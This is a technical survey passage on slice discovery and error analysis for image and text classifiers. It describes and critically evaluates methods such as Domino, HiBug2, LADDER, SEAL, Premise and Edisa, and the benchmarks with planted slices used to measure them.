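The subtraction keeps Domino from returning the name of the class. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for how much an image shows a car and one for how much it shows snow. A slice of cars in snow might average (0.9, 0.4), and all cars (0.9, 0.1). Without the subtraction, the word "car", at (1, 0), would score 0.9 and "snow", at (0, 1), would score 0.4. Subtracting the average for all cars from the slice's average leaves (0, 0.3), so "car" scores 0 and "snow" scores 0.3.

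Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this step on planted slices in photographs, counting synonyms as correct:

| Type of slice | True name ranked first | True name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy-label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

These rates are far above chance, since there are thousands of candidates. But a developer who read only the first phrase would miss the true name about six times in ten, and one who read the top ten would still miss it for roughly half the slices. Some of these misses probably come from the clustering, because no phrase can correctly name a slice that contains the wrong images.

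Domino can only return phrases already on its list, and one always scores highest, even when none fits. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports that Domino described one slice of bird photographs with "coast guards", who appeared in none of the pictures. On a dataset of faces, its descriptions left out race, the attribute behind the errors. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) lists nonsensical descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana". Others, such as "a photo of munitions and broom", made sense but were useless for testing because the researchers could not find matching images in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images.

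Domino's formula is also poorly suited to slices defined by the absence of something. For collapsed lungs without a chest drain, the slice average would differ from the class average in the direction away from phrases about drains. Domino returns the highest-scoring phrases, so it could miss "chest drain", which might score lowest of all.

### Describing every image first

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HIBUG2*, call this order "slice-then-tag" and reverse it. Their method, HiBug2, first describes every image with a fixed set of attributes, then measures the classifier's performance on combinations of them. This resembles the search that Gannamaneni and colleagues ran on attributes chosen by safety experts, except that a language model chooses the attributes. HiBug2 takes labeled images, the classifier's predictions and a description of the task:

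1. GPT-4, a model that accepts both images and text, proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. Some come from comparing pairs of images, and others from asking which features could blur the line between two categories.
2. GPT-4 lists possible values for each attribute, called tags, such as "sitting" for pose. It then gives every image one tag per attribute.
3. HiBug2 enumerates combinations of tags and discards any with fewer than 10 images. As in SliceLine, it can then discard all the narrower combinations too.
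4. It keeps combinations on which performance is more than 0.2 below the overall figure, and drops any that do better than a broader slice containing them.

Chen and colleagues ran HiBug2 on 4,250 photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, using combinations of three attributes. It returned 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another image–text model. The slices are easy to read. ResNet18 had trouble telling polar bears from white teddy bears that weren't holding anything. BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included a man-made object, such as a zoo fence.

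Some of these slices are probably due to chance. ResNet18 was 78% accurate on a separate test set. Even if it were equally accurate on every kind of image, its accuracy on ten random images would have about a 5% chance of being more than 20 points lower. HiBug2 examines many small groups with a fixed cutoff and, unlike Slice Finder, doesn't correct for repeated testing.

Wrong tags are another weakness. CLIP's tagging mistakes greatly distorted some of the error rates that Gannamaneni and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues argue that a few mistakes rarely change a slice's average performance, which is reasonable if tags are nearly always right.

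#### Whether each slice is a separate bug

Many of the 1,086 slices share tags, so Chen and colleagues tested whether fixing one would affect the others. They chose white, sitting teddy bears, fine-tuned ResNet18 on 20 new images that matched, and measured its accuracy again:

| Validation images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In the chosen slice | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| In error slices that share a tag with it | 84.0% | 86.2% |
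| In error slices that share no tag with it | 82.9% | 79.1% |

They concluded that slices with different tags are not necessarily distinct bugs, and attributed the drop in the last row to overfitting. The number of slices is therefore a poor measure of how many problems a classifier has. But this was one slice in one model, and all 20 images showed teddy bears. The fine-tuning may have made the classifier more likely to predict "teddy bear", which could explain the gains on some slices and losses on others.

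### Looking for what the errors lack

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use a language model to propose explanations, but give it evidence about the classifier's mistakes first. LADDER needs a trained classifier's inner features, labeled images and a collection of sentences, such as captions or radiology reports, which don't have to describe the same images. It works on one class at a time:

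1. It learns a linear map from the classifier's features into an image–text embedding space.
2. It averages the mapped features of the images the classifier got right and subtracts the average for those it got wrong.
3. It retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences that best match the difference. These should describe things that are common in the successes and missing from the errors.
4. A language model, which sees only the sentences, proposes attributes the classifier may depend on and writes five test sentences for each.
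5. LADDER scores every image by its similarity to the test sentences. Images below a threshold count as lacking the attribute, and they form an error slice if their error rate is at least 10% above that of the whole class.

The subtraction in step 2 makes absences easy to find. For pneumothorax, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and LADDER estimated that the classifier was right on about 98% of cases with a tube and 31% of those without. For water birds, the classifier's accuracy was 97.3% on birds that LADDER labeled as flying and 68.6% on the rest.

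LADDER may overstate these gaps because it uses the classifier's own features to decide which images have an attribute. Its sentences are chosen to match the difference between the classifier's successes and errors, so they can end up sorting images partly by how confident the classifier was. Ghosh and colleagues also had separate labels for chest tubes, and they report that a conventionally trained classifier was 60.3% accurate on pneumothorax cases without a tube, about twice LADDER's estimate. The two figures may come from different parts of the data, but a discrepancy this large is a reason to check LADDER's slices against independent labels.

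Recorded metadata avoids this problem. When Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model metadata from mammograms, it suggested age as a factor. The recorded ages then showed a 19.5% accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and the rest.

LADDER depends on its sentences mentioning the attribute behind a failure. On chest X-rays, real reports worked better than descriptions written by AI models. The language model can also add its own biases, so Ghosh and colleagues have experts validate the explanations before anyone acts on them. The team kept words such as "water" and "tube" out of the prompts, but the chest-drain shortcut is well known and may have been described in the model's training data. Rediscovering it is therefore weaker evidence that the method works than finding a failure nobody had described.

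### Using concepts inside the classifier

The descriptions so far come from an outside model, so they may not reflect how the classifier reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* avoids this by working only with concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then choose a label from those concepts alone. It also needs validation images labeled with both concepts and classes.

The method begins with the misclassified images and asks which concepts mattered most to each prediction. If *c* is the probability the model gives to a concept, and *ŷ* is its predicted distribution over classes, the concept's influence is

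(1 − *c*) × KL(*ŷ* with the concept set to absent ‖ *ŷ*) + *c* × KL(*ŷ* with the concept set to present ‖ *ŷ*).

The method keeps the most influential concepts for each class and fits a mixture model to the model's scores for them. It favors groups whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. To name a group, it changes one concept at a time and measures how much this affects which group an image belongs to. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords, each marked as present or absent and as right or wrong.

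In one group, the model mistook land birds for water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the training images labeled "medium size" showed water birds, so that mistake made the wrong class much more likely. The background alone did not explain the errors, since the model got roughly 80% of land birds on water right. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, another group consisted of sums where the model had read a 3 on the right as a 2.

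These explanations are more specific than a caption, but they require complete and accurate concept labels. The method recovered known slices better than competing methods in most comparisons, though the concept lists already included the relevant attributes, such as each bird's background. A developer with an ordinary classifier would also have to train a concept bottleneck model, whose failures might differ from the original classifier's.

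### From a sample of errors to the complete slice

*CB-SLICE* groups only misclassified images, so its groups cannot show how often the model classifies similar images correctly. Other methods can also return mostly misclassified images, as in Plumb and colleagues' example of photographs of zebras with people.

In presenting SemSlicer, their tool for labeling text by any criterion, Yang and colleagues distinguish such a sample from the complete slice, which contains every example of the concept in the dataset. Slice discovery finds areas with many errors, they point out, without checking whether those areas are complete by any definition a person would recognize. A classifier that does badly on the discovered slice often does not do badly on the complete one. They therefore treat slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and SemSlicer as a way to test them:

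1. The user enters a criterion, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question: "Is the text related to muslim?" A language model or a person can refine the wording.
2. SemSlicer can add eight example texts with answers. In the best automatic version, it chose varied texts from the dataset and had GPT-4 answer the question for each.
3. A smaller, cheaper language model answers the question for every text in the dataset. The texts with a "yes" form the slice.

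Keyword search is a poor way to find the examples that match a description. In a set of hotel reviews, only 5.9% of the reviews about location contained the word "location". A longer list of terms, written after close inspection of the data, still found just 65% of those reviews.

Yang and colleagues compared SemSlicer with 26 existing slices in four datasets. When a person helped write the questions, SemSlicer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 75.9%. Scores ranged from 96.5% for comments about trans people in one dataset to 10.9% for comments about men in another. Yang and colleagues also inspected 40 texts that SemSlicer had supposedly included wrongly and judged that 24 did belong, such as a comment that mentioned "scripture" and should have counted as related to Christianity.

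The best automatic version had an average F1 score of 71.6%. This was accurate enough to identify all seven slices on which the classifiers did significantly worse, though it wrongly flagged one other. Building a slice from 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

A complete slice can also show users that they chose the wrong words. One researcher asked for texts about gender and found that many of the results merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher was interested in power imbalances, and SemSlicer built new slices for those in seven minutes.

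### What naming first gains and loses

Researchers still use both orders, describing slices either after finding them or before testing them. Liu and colleagues find slices first and then summarize the features associated with errors. In Zhang's method for locating objects, a language model proposes failure patterns, and a vision–language model ties them to regions of the image before the statistical test.

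Starting from words makes every slice readable and lets anyone check a description against new data. It also lets people look for failures that the test set barely covers. To predict such failures, Chen and colleagues swapped tags in known error slices for similar ones, and separately had GPT-4 suggest risky combinations. Across three tasks, average performance on the predicted slices was 7.6% to 64.6% lower than overall performance.

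The drawback is that the search can find only slices its vocabulary can describe. For example, few people would think to list resemblance to clock hands as an attribute, so the search would miss InfEmbed's slice of vine snakes and analog clocks. Domino's phrase list probably wouldn't have a name for this slice either, but clustering would still leave a group of images for someone to examine. A method that starts from words would never form the group, and the developer would have no sign that anything was missing.

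## Error analysis tools for text classifiers

The words in a text are not always enough to describe an error slice, because a word can appear in texts that have little else in common, and some failures depend more on grammar or tone than on any particular word. Before large language models could label text on demand, researchers studied classifiers of sentiment, toxicity and inference (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither) in two ways. Some built tools for testing an analyst's suspicions, and others searched automatically for words or clusters associated with errors.

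### Testing an analyst's idea

The traditional method is to read a sample of mistakes and sort them into categories. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) looked at ten papers that did this and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. Reading only errors also hides how often the model handles similar texts correctly.

Errudite is a tool that lets analysts query the whole dataset instead of relying on a sample. The analyst describes a group by properties such as length, parts of speech or named-entity types, and Errudite finds every matching example, whether the model got it right or wrong.

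Their main example is a question-answering model called BiDAF, which reads a Wikipedia passage and picks out the words that answer a question. For a question about who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF named another composer from the same passage. A natural suspicion is that it knows it needs a person's name but gets distracted by other names. To check this, the analyst adds one condition at a time. In the query, *g* is the correct answer, *c* is the passage and *p(m)* is the model's answer:

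| Condition added | Meaning | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | All questions | 68% |
| `ENT(g) != ""` | The correct answer is an entity, such as a person, place or date | 80% |
| `count(token(c, pattern=ENT(g))) > count(token(g, pattern=ENT(g)))` | The passage contains other entities of that type | 79% |
| `ENT(g) == ENT(p(m))` | The model's answer is also of that type | 88% |

A final condition, `f1(m) == 0`, keeps only answers that share no words with the correct one, which leaves 192 questions, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors. In the table, accuracy is almost the same whether or not the analyst requires a distractor (79% against 80%), which suggests that distractors are not a serious weakness. Someone who saw only the 192 errors would probably conclude that they are. The rise to 88% is less informative, because a correct answer always has the right type and so the last condition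 in the table can remove only wrong answers.

Errudite can also edit texts by rule to test what caused an error. Wu and colleagues replaced BiDAF's wrong answer with "#" in all 192 passages and reran the model. It answered 91 questions correctly, gave a different wrong answer to 56, and chose the "#" for 45. They concluded that distractors had caused the 91 errors. But removing a model's first choice tends to promote its second, which may be correct whatever caused the original mistake. Making the same edit for other kinds of errors would show whether it corrects them as often.

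In a 90-minute study, ten people with experience building such models tried to reproduce an error category from the original BiDAF paper, "imprecise answer boundaries". Their confidence that they had captured it averaged 4.8 out of 5, but their groups covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One participant counted answers that were off by at most two words at either end, while another required a high overlap score. A category that seems obvious in words can give very different error rates unless it is defined precisely.

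#### Testing one ability at a time

Errudite can only query texts that the dataset contains. With CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), the analyst writes new ones. The analyst lists abilities the model should have, such as understanding negation, and tests each in up to three ways. The first uses simple sentences with a known answer, such as "The room was not clean" for a sentiment classifier. The second changes a text in a way that should not affect the prediction, such as swapping one city for another, and checks that the prediction stays the same. The third changes a text in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, such as adding a complaint.

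Robustness Gym (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) combines several such approaches in one toolkit. Users can compare accuracy on chosen groups, apply automatic edits, run adversarial attacks, or use ready-made test sets.

Azimuth, which the software company ServiceNow released as open source in April 2022, has many of the checks built in. It attaches "smart tags" to texts according to fixed rules (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, *Azimuth*, 2022). Some tags mark very short texts or sentences with no verb. Others mark texts whose nearest neighbors in an embedding space belong to a different class, or whose predicted class changes after a small edit that should not affect it. The user can filter by tag, compare accuracy, and mark individual texts for relabeling or removal.

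Azimuth saves the analyst from writing queries, but it does not search for unknown slices. A failure on sarcastic reviews, for example, would show up only if sarcasm coincided with a tag. CheckList and Robustness Gym have the same limitation. In *SEAL*, Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022) objected that such tools leave practitioners to decide which groups to examine, which is slow and makes problems easy to overlook.

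### Searching for words that go with errors

One way to automate the search is to treat every word as a recorded attribute, as though the dataset were a table with thousands of yes-or-no columns. Yuan, Vig and Rajani (2022) did this in *iSEA*. Their tool finds rules such as "contains *island*":

1. It lists the words and the two- and three-word phrases in the texts, along with general features such as length.
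2. It trains a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict which texts the classifier gets wrong. It keeps only the words and phrases that the forest finds useful, usually fewer than 500.
3. It measures the error rate on texts that contain each remaining word or phrase, then on texts that match a combination.
4. It reports groups that cover at least 5% of the data and have an above-average error rate, with a significance test for each.

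Like SliceLine's minimum size, iSEA's 5% threshold excludes small slices, however high their error rate. iSEA also never uses rules based on the absence of a word, because they are hard to interpret, so it could easily miss a text version of the chest-drain problem.

Yuan and colleagues illustrated iSEA with an imaginary developer using it on a real inference classifier. They trained the classifier on government documents, where it was 80% accurate, and tested it on travel writing, where it was 72% accurate. Texts containing "island" had one of the highest error rates. The word appeared in only 15 training examples, but it did not explain all of the errors. Some involved facts about geography or plants that the model might never have seen. In another text that mentioned an island, the model failed to connect "financial center" with banks, although "financial" appeared more than 1,000 times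 in training.

Three research engineers specializing in language processing also tried iSEA on a Twitter sentiment classifier. All three completed the analysis, and two noticed possible labeling mistakes. The engineers spent most of their time reading individual tweets, and one found rules based on prepositions hard to interpret. These interviews suggest that iSEA is useful for choosing what to read, though they did not measure whether the engineers' explanations were correct.

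#### Choosing a short list of patterns

A search like this can return hundreds of overlapping rules. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer et al., 2022) introduces Premise, a method meant to produce a short list with little repetition. Premise looks for the set of word patterns that allows the shortest description of the data, on the principle that a real regularity makes data easier to compress.

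Suppose someone already knows which texts the classifier got wrong and wants to record which texts contain a certain word. If the word appears in *n* of *N* texts, there are C(*N*, *n*) possible ways to choose those texts, so recording which ones they are takes

log₂ C(*N*, *n*) bits.

Describing the errors and the correct predictions separately takes

log₂ C(*N*₋, *n*₋) + log₂ C(*N*₊, *n*₊) bits,

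where the minus sign refers to errors and the plus sign to correct predictions. If the word is much more common among the errors, the second description is shorter.

Premise keeps a word pattern if it shortens the total description of the data. Suppose a classifier mislabels half of 2,000 texts, and a word appears in 200 of the 2,000. Recording which texts contain the word takes about 933 bits if all the texts are described together. If 180 of the 200 texts are errors, describing the errors and the correct predictions separately takes about 813 bits, a saving of 120. If the 200 texts are evenly split, the saving is only about 4 bits. Writing down each pattern also takes some bits, so Premise would keep the word in the first case and reject it in the second. A second pattern that covers mostly the same texts saves little, which keeps the list short.

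Premise starts with single words and repeatedly adds or merges patterns, each time choosing the candidate that most shortens the description of the data. A statistical test filters out weak candidates. A pattern can also include alternatives, such as "what" together with any one of "color", "colors" or "colour". Premise takes these alternatives from words with similar embeddings.

On artificial data with known patterns, Premise had an F1 score close to 1 in most tests, while the most robust alternatives usually scored below 0.6. Slice Finder, the search over recorded attributes described earlier, did not finish any run within 12 hours because text has so many possible attributes.

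Hedderich and colleagues then applied Premise to two real tasks. In one, a model answered questions about images, and error patterns such as "how, many" showed that it had trouble counting. Patterns associated with correct answers could also be revealing. The model was almost always right about who took a photograph, because the answer was nearly always "photographer".

In the other task, a model had to find names in text. Its F1 score was 0.93 on the dataset it was trained for but only 0.61 on OntoNotes, a broader collection. Premise summarized the errors in 190 patterns, compared with about 4,100 from Anchors, a method that explains predictions one at a time. One pattern included "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" and led the researchers to Bible passages in which nobody had labeled the names, so the fault in this noisy-label slice was in the test data.

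Fine-tuning the model on five sentences for each of the top 50 patterns raised its score to 0.67, whereas fine-tuning on randomly chosen sentences raised it only to 0.62. The patterns therefore helped identify what the model lacked, although part of the gain may have come from learning how OntoNotes labels names.

In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) also learned readable rules from the errors of two question-answering models and used the rules to improve the models modestly.

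Premise reduces each text to the set of words it contains. This works well for the word pair "how, many", because the two words together nearly always indicate a counting question. But "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so Premise cannot distinguish them.

### Clustering texts and naming the clusters

Embeddings can capture similarities that individual words miss. D'Eon and colleagues applied Spotlight, their method for finding high-loss regions of embedding space, to 20,000 Amazon reviews. The classifier labeled each review positive or negative and had been trained on English sentences from another sentiment dataset.

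d'Eon and colleagues found it hard to see patterns by reading the reviews in each spotlight, so they listed the words that were unusually common there. The first spotlight contained Spanish reviews, which the classifier consistently rated as negative. The second contained long reviews of novels, and the third contained reviews that mentioned returns and other customer-service matters, which the classifier rated as extremely negative.

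The Spanish slice is the most convincing. Its word list includes "que", "como" and "y", which makes the cause obvious. The word list for the novels slice is much less clear, with "super", "wearing", "job" and "bigger" among the top five. "Que" and "las" also appear in the customer-service list, so the third spotlight apparently still included some Spanish reviews.

Reading the reviews with the highest loss would have been less useful, because nearly all of them had the wrong label. One called a CD "a waste of money" but had a rating of four or five stars. Searching for a region of embedding space helped Spotlight avoid these isolated labeling errors. GEORGE, which clusters each class separately, also found Spanish reviews but mixed them with other positive reviews.

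Results on SQuAD, the question-answering dataset Wu and colleagues had used, were ambiguous. The spotlights tended to select questions about packet switching and civil disobedience, the two topics with the highest loss, although Spotlight was not given the topic labels. D'Eon and colleagues found little other structure. A question-answering model produces a separate list of numbers for each word in the passage, so it was unclear which list should represent the whole question. They used the list for a special marker and suspected that a richer representation would have worked better.

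#### Names from a language model

SEAL, the tool from Rajani and colleagues, hands the job of describing clusters to a language model:

1. It takes the examples with the highest loss, typically the top 2%.
2. It clusters their last-layer features with k-means. For *n* examples, it uses about √(*n*/2) clusters.
3. It gives the texts in each cluster to GPT-3 and asks for a short label based on their topics or concepts.
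4. If a cluster has more than about 25 texts, GPT-3 tends to return something generic, such as "restaurant reviews". SEAL therefore splits large clusters before naming them.

Rajani and colleagues then measured the classifier's accuracy on all texts in the evaluation set that fit each description, so the error rate included similar texts outside the original cluster. These are some of the results:

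| Dataset (overall accuracy) | Label from GPT-3 | Texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (95%) | Club reviews | 574 | 90% |
| Yelp (95%) | Waterfront business reviews | 11 | 72% |
| Amazon (89%) | Vacuum cleaner reviews | 34 | 76% |
| Amazon (89%) | Reviews of the book *Eragon* | 28 | 67% |
| IMDB (86%) | Reviews of movies starring "Bill" | 644 | 79% |

The 72% accuracy for waterfront businesses comes from only three errors in 11 reviews. Like Barlow, SEAL forms and scores its groups on the same data, so some groups will look bad by chance. The result for clubs is harder to attribute to chance, because 90% accuracy means about 57 errors, compared with the 29 expected at the overall error rate.

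Even when a drop in accuracy is real, these labels do little to explain it. A classifier probably does not fail because a review is about vacuum cleaners. In a case study with the Yelp classifier, a user who read the high-loss reviews noticed that many customers had expected a bad experience and then had a good one. This could plausibly cause a sentiment classifier to fail, but a tool that looks for topics could easily miss it because it applies equally to restaurants, dentists and nightclubs.

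Some of SEAL's group names included a judgment, such as "trashy movies", that contradicted the reviews' recorded sentiment. Many of these reviews turned out to be mislabeled. Spotlight's results on Amazon suggest this would happen, since SEAL starts from the examples with the highest loss.

### Measuring whether the methods work on text

These demonstrations show that automated tools can find interesting groups, but not how often they succeed. In *Discover, Explain, Improve*, Hua, Jin and colleagues (2023) built the DEIM benchmark to measure this, along with a new method called Edisa. Six of their nine datasets covered tasks such as grammar, sentiment and inference, and the other three contained online comments in which the classifier had to detect toxicity. On each dataset, they trained classifiers based on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

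Edisa is a variant of the mixture model in Domino. Domino treats labels and predictions as categories. Edisa instead uses the predicted probabilities *p* and the error *e* = *y* − *p*, the same difference between true label and prediction that InfEmbed uses. If a comment is toxic and the classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 0.1, the error for that class is 0.9. If the probability is 0.45, the error is 0.55, so Edisa can distinguish a confident mistake from a near miss. It scores how well an example fits slice *j* by

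P(*S* = *j*) × P(*z* | *S* = *j*)^γ × P(*e* | *S* = *j*)^λ₁ × P(*p* | *S* = *j*)^λ₂,

where *z* is the embedding and the exponents control how much each part counts. Each example goes to the slice with the highest score.

#### Predicting errors on new text

Hua and colleagues fitted Edisa to labeled data, picked out the slices with low accuracy, and then assigned new texts to slices without using their labels. They flagged every text that fell into a low-accuracy slice and counted how many of these the classifier had really got wrong. The table shows averages over the nine datasets:

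| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63.3% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| Domino | 50.7% | 46.7% | 37.7% |
| Least confident predictions | 51.3% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| Random choice | 31.2% | 31.6% | 18.1% |

Domino did no better than picking the classifier's least confident predictions, a method that requires no clustering. Edisa did better on average, but its lead varied widely between tasks. With BERT, it beat the confidence method by about 26 percentage points on the three toxicity datasets and by only about 5 on the other six.

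Some of these figures also come from very few texts. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Edisa flagged 38 sentences with BERT and six with ELECTRA. The BERT result also depended on the setting γ. BERT misclassified 63% of the flagged sentences when γ was 0.15, compared with 50% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.05. Hua and colleagues chose the settings using held-out CoLA data. On QNLI, a larger dataset, the result stayed between 59% and 63% over the same range of γ.

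They also tried reversing the flagged predictions, or choosing another label when there were more than two. With two classes, this helps only if more than half of the flagged predictions are wrong. This raised accuracy on average by 2.8 points for BERT and 2.9 for RoBERTa, but lowered it by 0.2 for ELECTRA. Almost all the gain again came from the toxicity datasets. On CoLA, BERT improved by 0.9 points.

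#### Recovering known linguistic features

Another test measured whether the methods could group errors that shared a known feature, such as negation, long sentences or a mention of a particular religion. For each feature, Hua and colleagues mixed the misclassified texts that had it (the targets) with an equal number of randomly chosen texts. On average, Edisa placed 59.1% of the targets in error slices (its recall), and Domino placed 53.5%. Average precision was 19.4% for Edisa and 19.1% for Domino.

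Precision would normally be the share of texts in the error slices that are targets, but the published figures don't fit that definition. Suppose there are 100 targets and 100 random texts. A method that found 59 targets could include at most 100 other texts, so its precision would be at least 59 / 159, or 37%. Averaging over features and datasets lowers this minimum, but average precision still could not be less than half of average recall, and half of average recall is about 30% here.

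Hua and colleagues don't give a formula for precision. Either targets made up less than half of the data, or the researchers calculated it in some other way. The 19.4% therefore doesn't show that four out of five texts in Edisa's error slices were irrelevant. It can still be used to compare the two methods, which had almost the same precision.

The same team designed Edisa and the benchmark, and used different settings for the two tests, giving more weight to the error *e* when recovering features. They did tune Domino by hand instead of running it with unsuitable defaults, but an independent comparison would be stronger evidence for Edisa's advantage.

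### Why text is harder

A person can see in a few seconds that twenty photographs all show snow. Reading twenty of the Amazon reviews in Spotlight's results takes several minutes, because they averaged about 80 words, and the feature they share may be a single clause in each. Comparing word counts is faster, but it reveals a pattern only when the reviews that share it also share distinctive words, as reviews in Spanish do.

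Embeddings have a related weakness, because they mix what a text is about with how it is written. BERT, for example, wrongly accepted "That's the most kind answer that I ever heard" as grammatical. A useful slice would group this sentence with others that misuse "most", whatever their subject. An embedding that mainly reflects meaning would place it near the correct version, "That's the kindest answer that I ever heard", which has the opposite label.

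DEIM provides some evidence of this problem. Hua and colleagues measured the share of linguistic features that Edisa found, counting a feature as found if it was significantly more common in at least one error slice than in the rest of the data. On the six general datasets, where the features concerned grammar and wording, the full version of Edisa found an average of 64%, compared with 32% for a version that clustered on embeddings alone. On the toxicity datasets, where the features were groups of people mentioned in the comments, the two versions found 92% and 94%, respectively. Embeddings alone were therefore sufficient for finding the groups mentioned in comments, but much less so for finding features of grammar and wording. Hua and colleagues suggest that clustering on embeddings alone tends to group sentences with similar meanings.

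These percentages are probably somewhat inflated, since a feature counted as found if it passed a 5% significance test in any slice. But the same test applied to both kinds of feature, so it doesn't readily explain why embeddings did so much worse on grammar. The difference may help explain why Edisa's advantage was largest on toxic comments.

Edisa assigns each text to a single slice, which Hua and colleagues acknowledge is too simple. One review might be long, in Spanish, about a novel and full of complaints about delivery, and so belong to several slices at once. Edisa also works only with classifiers built on models such as BERT, which turn a text into an embedding, and not with models that generate text, such as GPT.

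## Benchmarks with planted slices and what the methods miss

A developer who runs a slice discovery method needs to know its recall, the share of a classifier's failures that the method usually finds. Nobody can measure recall on an ordinary classifier, because that requires a complete list of the classifier's failures. Even ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 possible slices, since a definition can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. Photographs vary in far more than ten ways, and most datasets record few of them.

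Early tests avoided this problem in two ways. Some researchers reported the size or error rate of the slices a method returned, which does not measure whether the slices are coherent. Others checked whether a method found failures known from earlier work, such as blond men in CelebA, but this does not measure how many unknown failures the method missed.

Researchers plant slices because they otherwise lack a list of the groups on which a classifier fails. They make the classifier fail on groups they have chosen, run a slice discovery method without giving it those groups, and compare its output with them.

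### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large benchmark of this kind to test Domino. They call each test case a setting. It consists of a dataset, a classifier and labels that mark one or more planted slices. They started from datasets that already had detailed labels, such as CelebA with its 40 attributes per face, and planted slices in three ways:

- **Rare slices:** they removed images until one subclass made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
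- **Correlation slices:** they sampled the data so that the label and another attribute had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8.
- **Noisy-label slices:** they gave 1% to 30% of the examples in one subclass the wrong label.

They then trained a network on each dataset and kept the setting if accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on the slice than on the rest of the data. This left 1,235 settings:

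| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy-label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

About 80% of the settings use photographs and 57% involve correlation slices, so an average over all of them is weak evidence of how well a method handles rare diseases in X-rays.

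Another 1,603 settings use the synthetic models described earlier, which make random predictions. On photographs, these models were right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it.

A method succeeds if, for every planted slice, at least one returned slice has precision above a chosen threshold. By this standard, Domino identified 36% of the planted slices. The paper gives the figure for earlier methods as "no more than 23%" in one place and as 12 percentage points below Domino, or 24%, in another. Rounding could explain the difference.

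Success depends on precision alone, so a method gets full credit for returning a small part of a slice. Plumb and colleagues point out that this can mislead users. In three of Domino's published examples, the planted slices were people wearing glasses, people with brown hair, and smiling people, but the images Domino returned showed men wearing glasses, women with brown hair, and smiling women. All of these images belonged to the planted slices, but a user could easily have concluded that the classifier was biased by gender.

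The public version of the benchmark, called dcbench, is smaller. Yu and colleagues counted 886 settings in it, with 520 for correlation slices, 118 for rare slices and 248 for noisy-label slices. All of them use photographs from CelebA or ImageNet. Many settings list more than one planted slice, but they found that the classifier did better on a number of these slices than it did overall. A method should ignore such slices, but a careless evaluation would count each one it ignored as a miss.

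### SpotCheck's generated images

To measure recall, researchers need a classifier whose only failures are the planted ones. Plumb and colleagues achieved this by generating their own images. Each SpotCheck image has a plain or speckled background and may contain a square, a rectangle, a circle or some text. Objects can be large or small, blue or orange, and solid or striped. The classifier predicts whether the image contains a square.

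The researchers created 100 configurations, each with its own dataset, classifier and planted slices. In each dataset, six to eight features varied from image to image. Each classifier had one to three planted slices, and each slice was a combination of five to seven features, such as a striped orange square with small text on a speckled background. The researchers mislabeled every training image in the planted slices but labeled all the test images correctly. They chose the number of slices and the number of features independently to measure the effect of each.

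SpotCheck also rules out sets of slices that have more than one correct description. Suppose a classifier fails on striped squares and on solid squares with a circle. One could equally say that it fails on squares with a circle and on striped squares without one. The two descriptions cover the same images, but a method that returned the second pair would score zero if the benchmark expected the first. SpotCheck prevents this by making any two planted slices in a classifier differ on at least two of the same features, which natural failures are not guaranteed to do.

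### How the discovery rate works

SpotCheck's scores use two thresholds, both set at 0.8 for the generated images:

1. A returned slice belongs to a planted slice if at least 80% of its images come from that planted slice.
2. A method covers a planted slice if the returned slices that belong to it, taken together, contain at least 80% of its images.
3. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that the method covers.
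4. The false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that belong to no planted slice.

The second step combines returned slices to allow for methods that split one failure into several slices. If a method returns zebras with people and zebras without people, a user can work out that the classifier fails on zebras. Real failures can also be scattered. Plumb and colleagues examined a classifier that failed on neckties without people, and pictures of cats wearing ties lay apart from the other failures in its features, so a method would probably return them separately.

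As an example, take a classifier with two planted slices, A and B, of 100 images each. A method returns four slices with no images in common:

| Returned slice | Size | From A | From B | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 150 | 0 | 80 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 18 | 0.90 |

Slices 1 and 2 belong to A and together contain 85 of its images, so the method covers A. Slice 4 belongs to B but contains only 18 of its images. Slice 3 contains 80 images from B, but its precision is too low for it to count. The method therefore misses B, and the discovery rate is 1/2. A test of precision alone would count both failures as found, because slice 4 is almost pure. With both thresholds at 0.5, slice 3 would also count, and the discovery rate would rise to 1.

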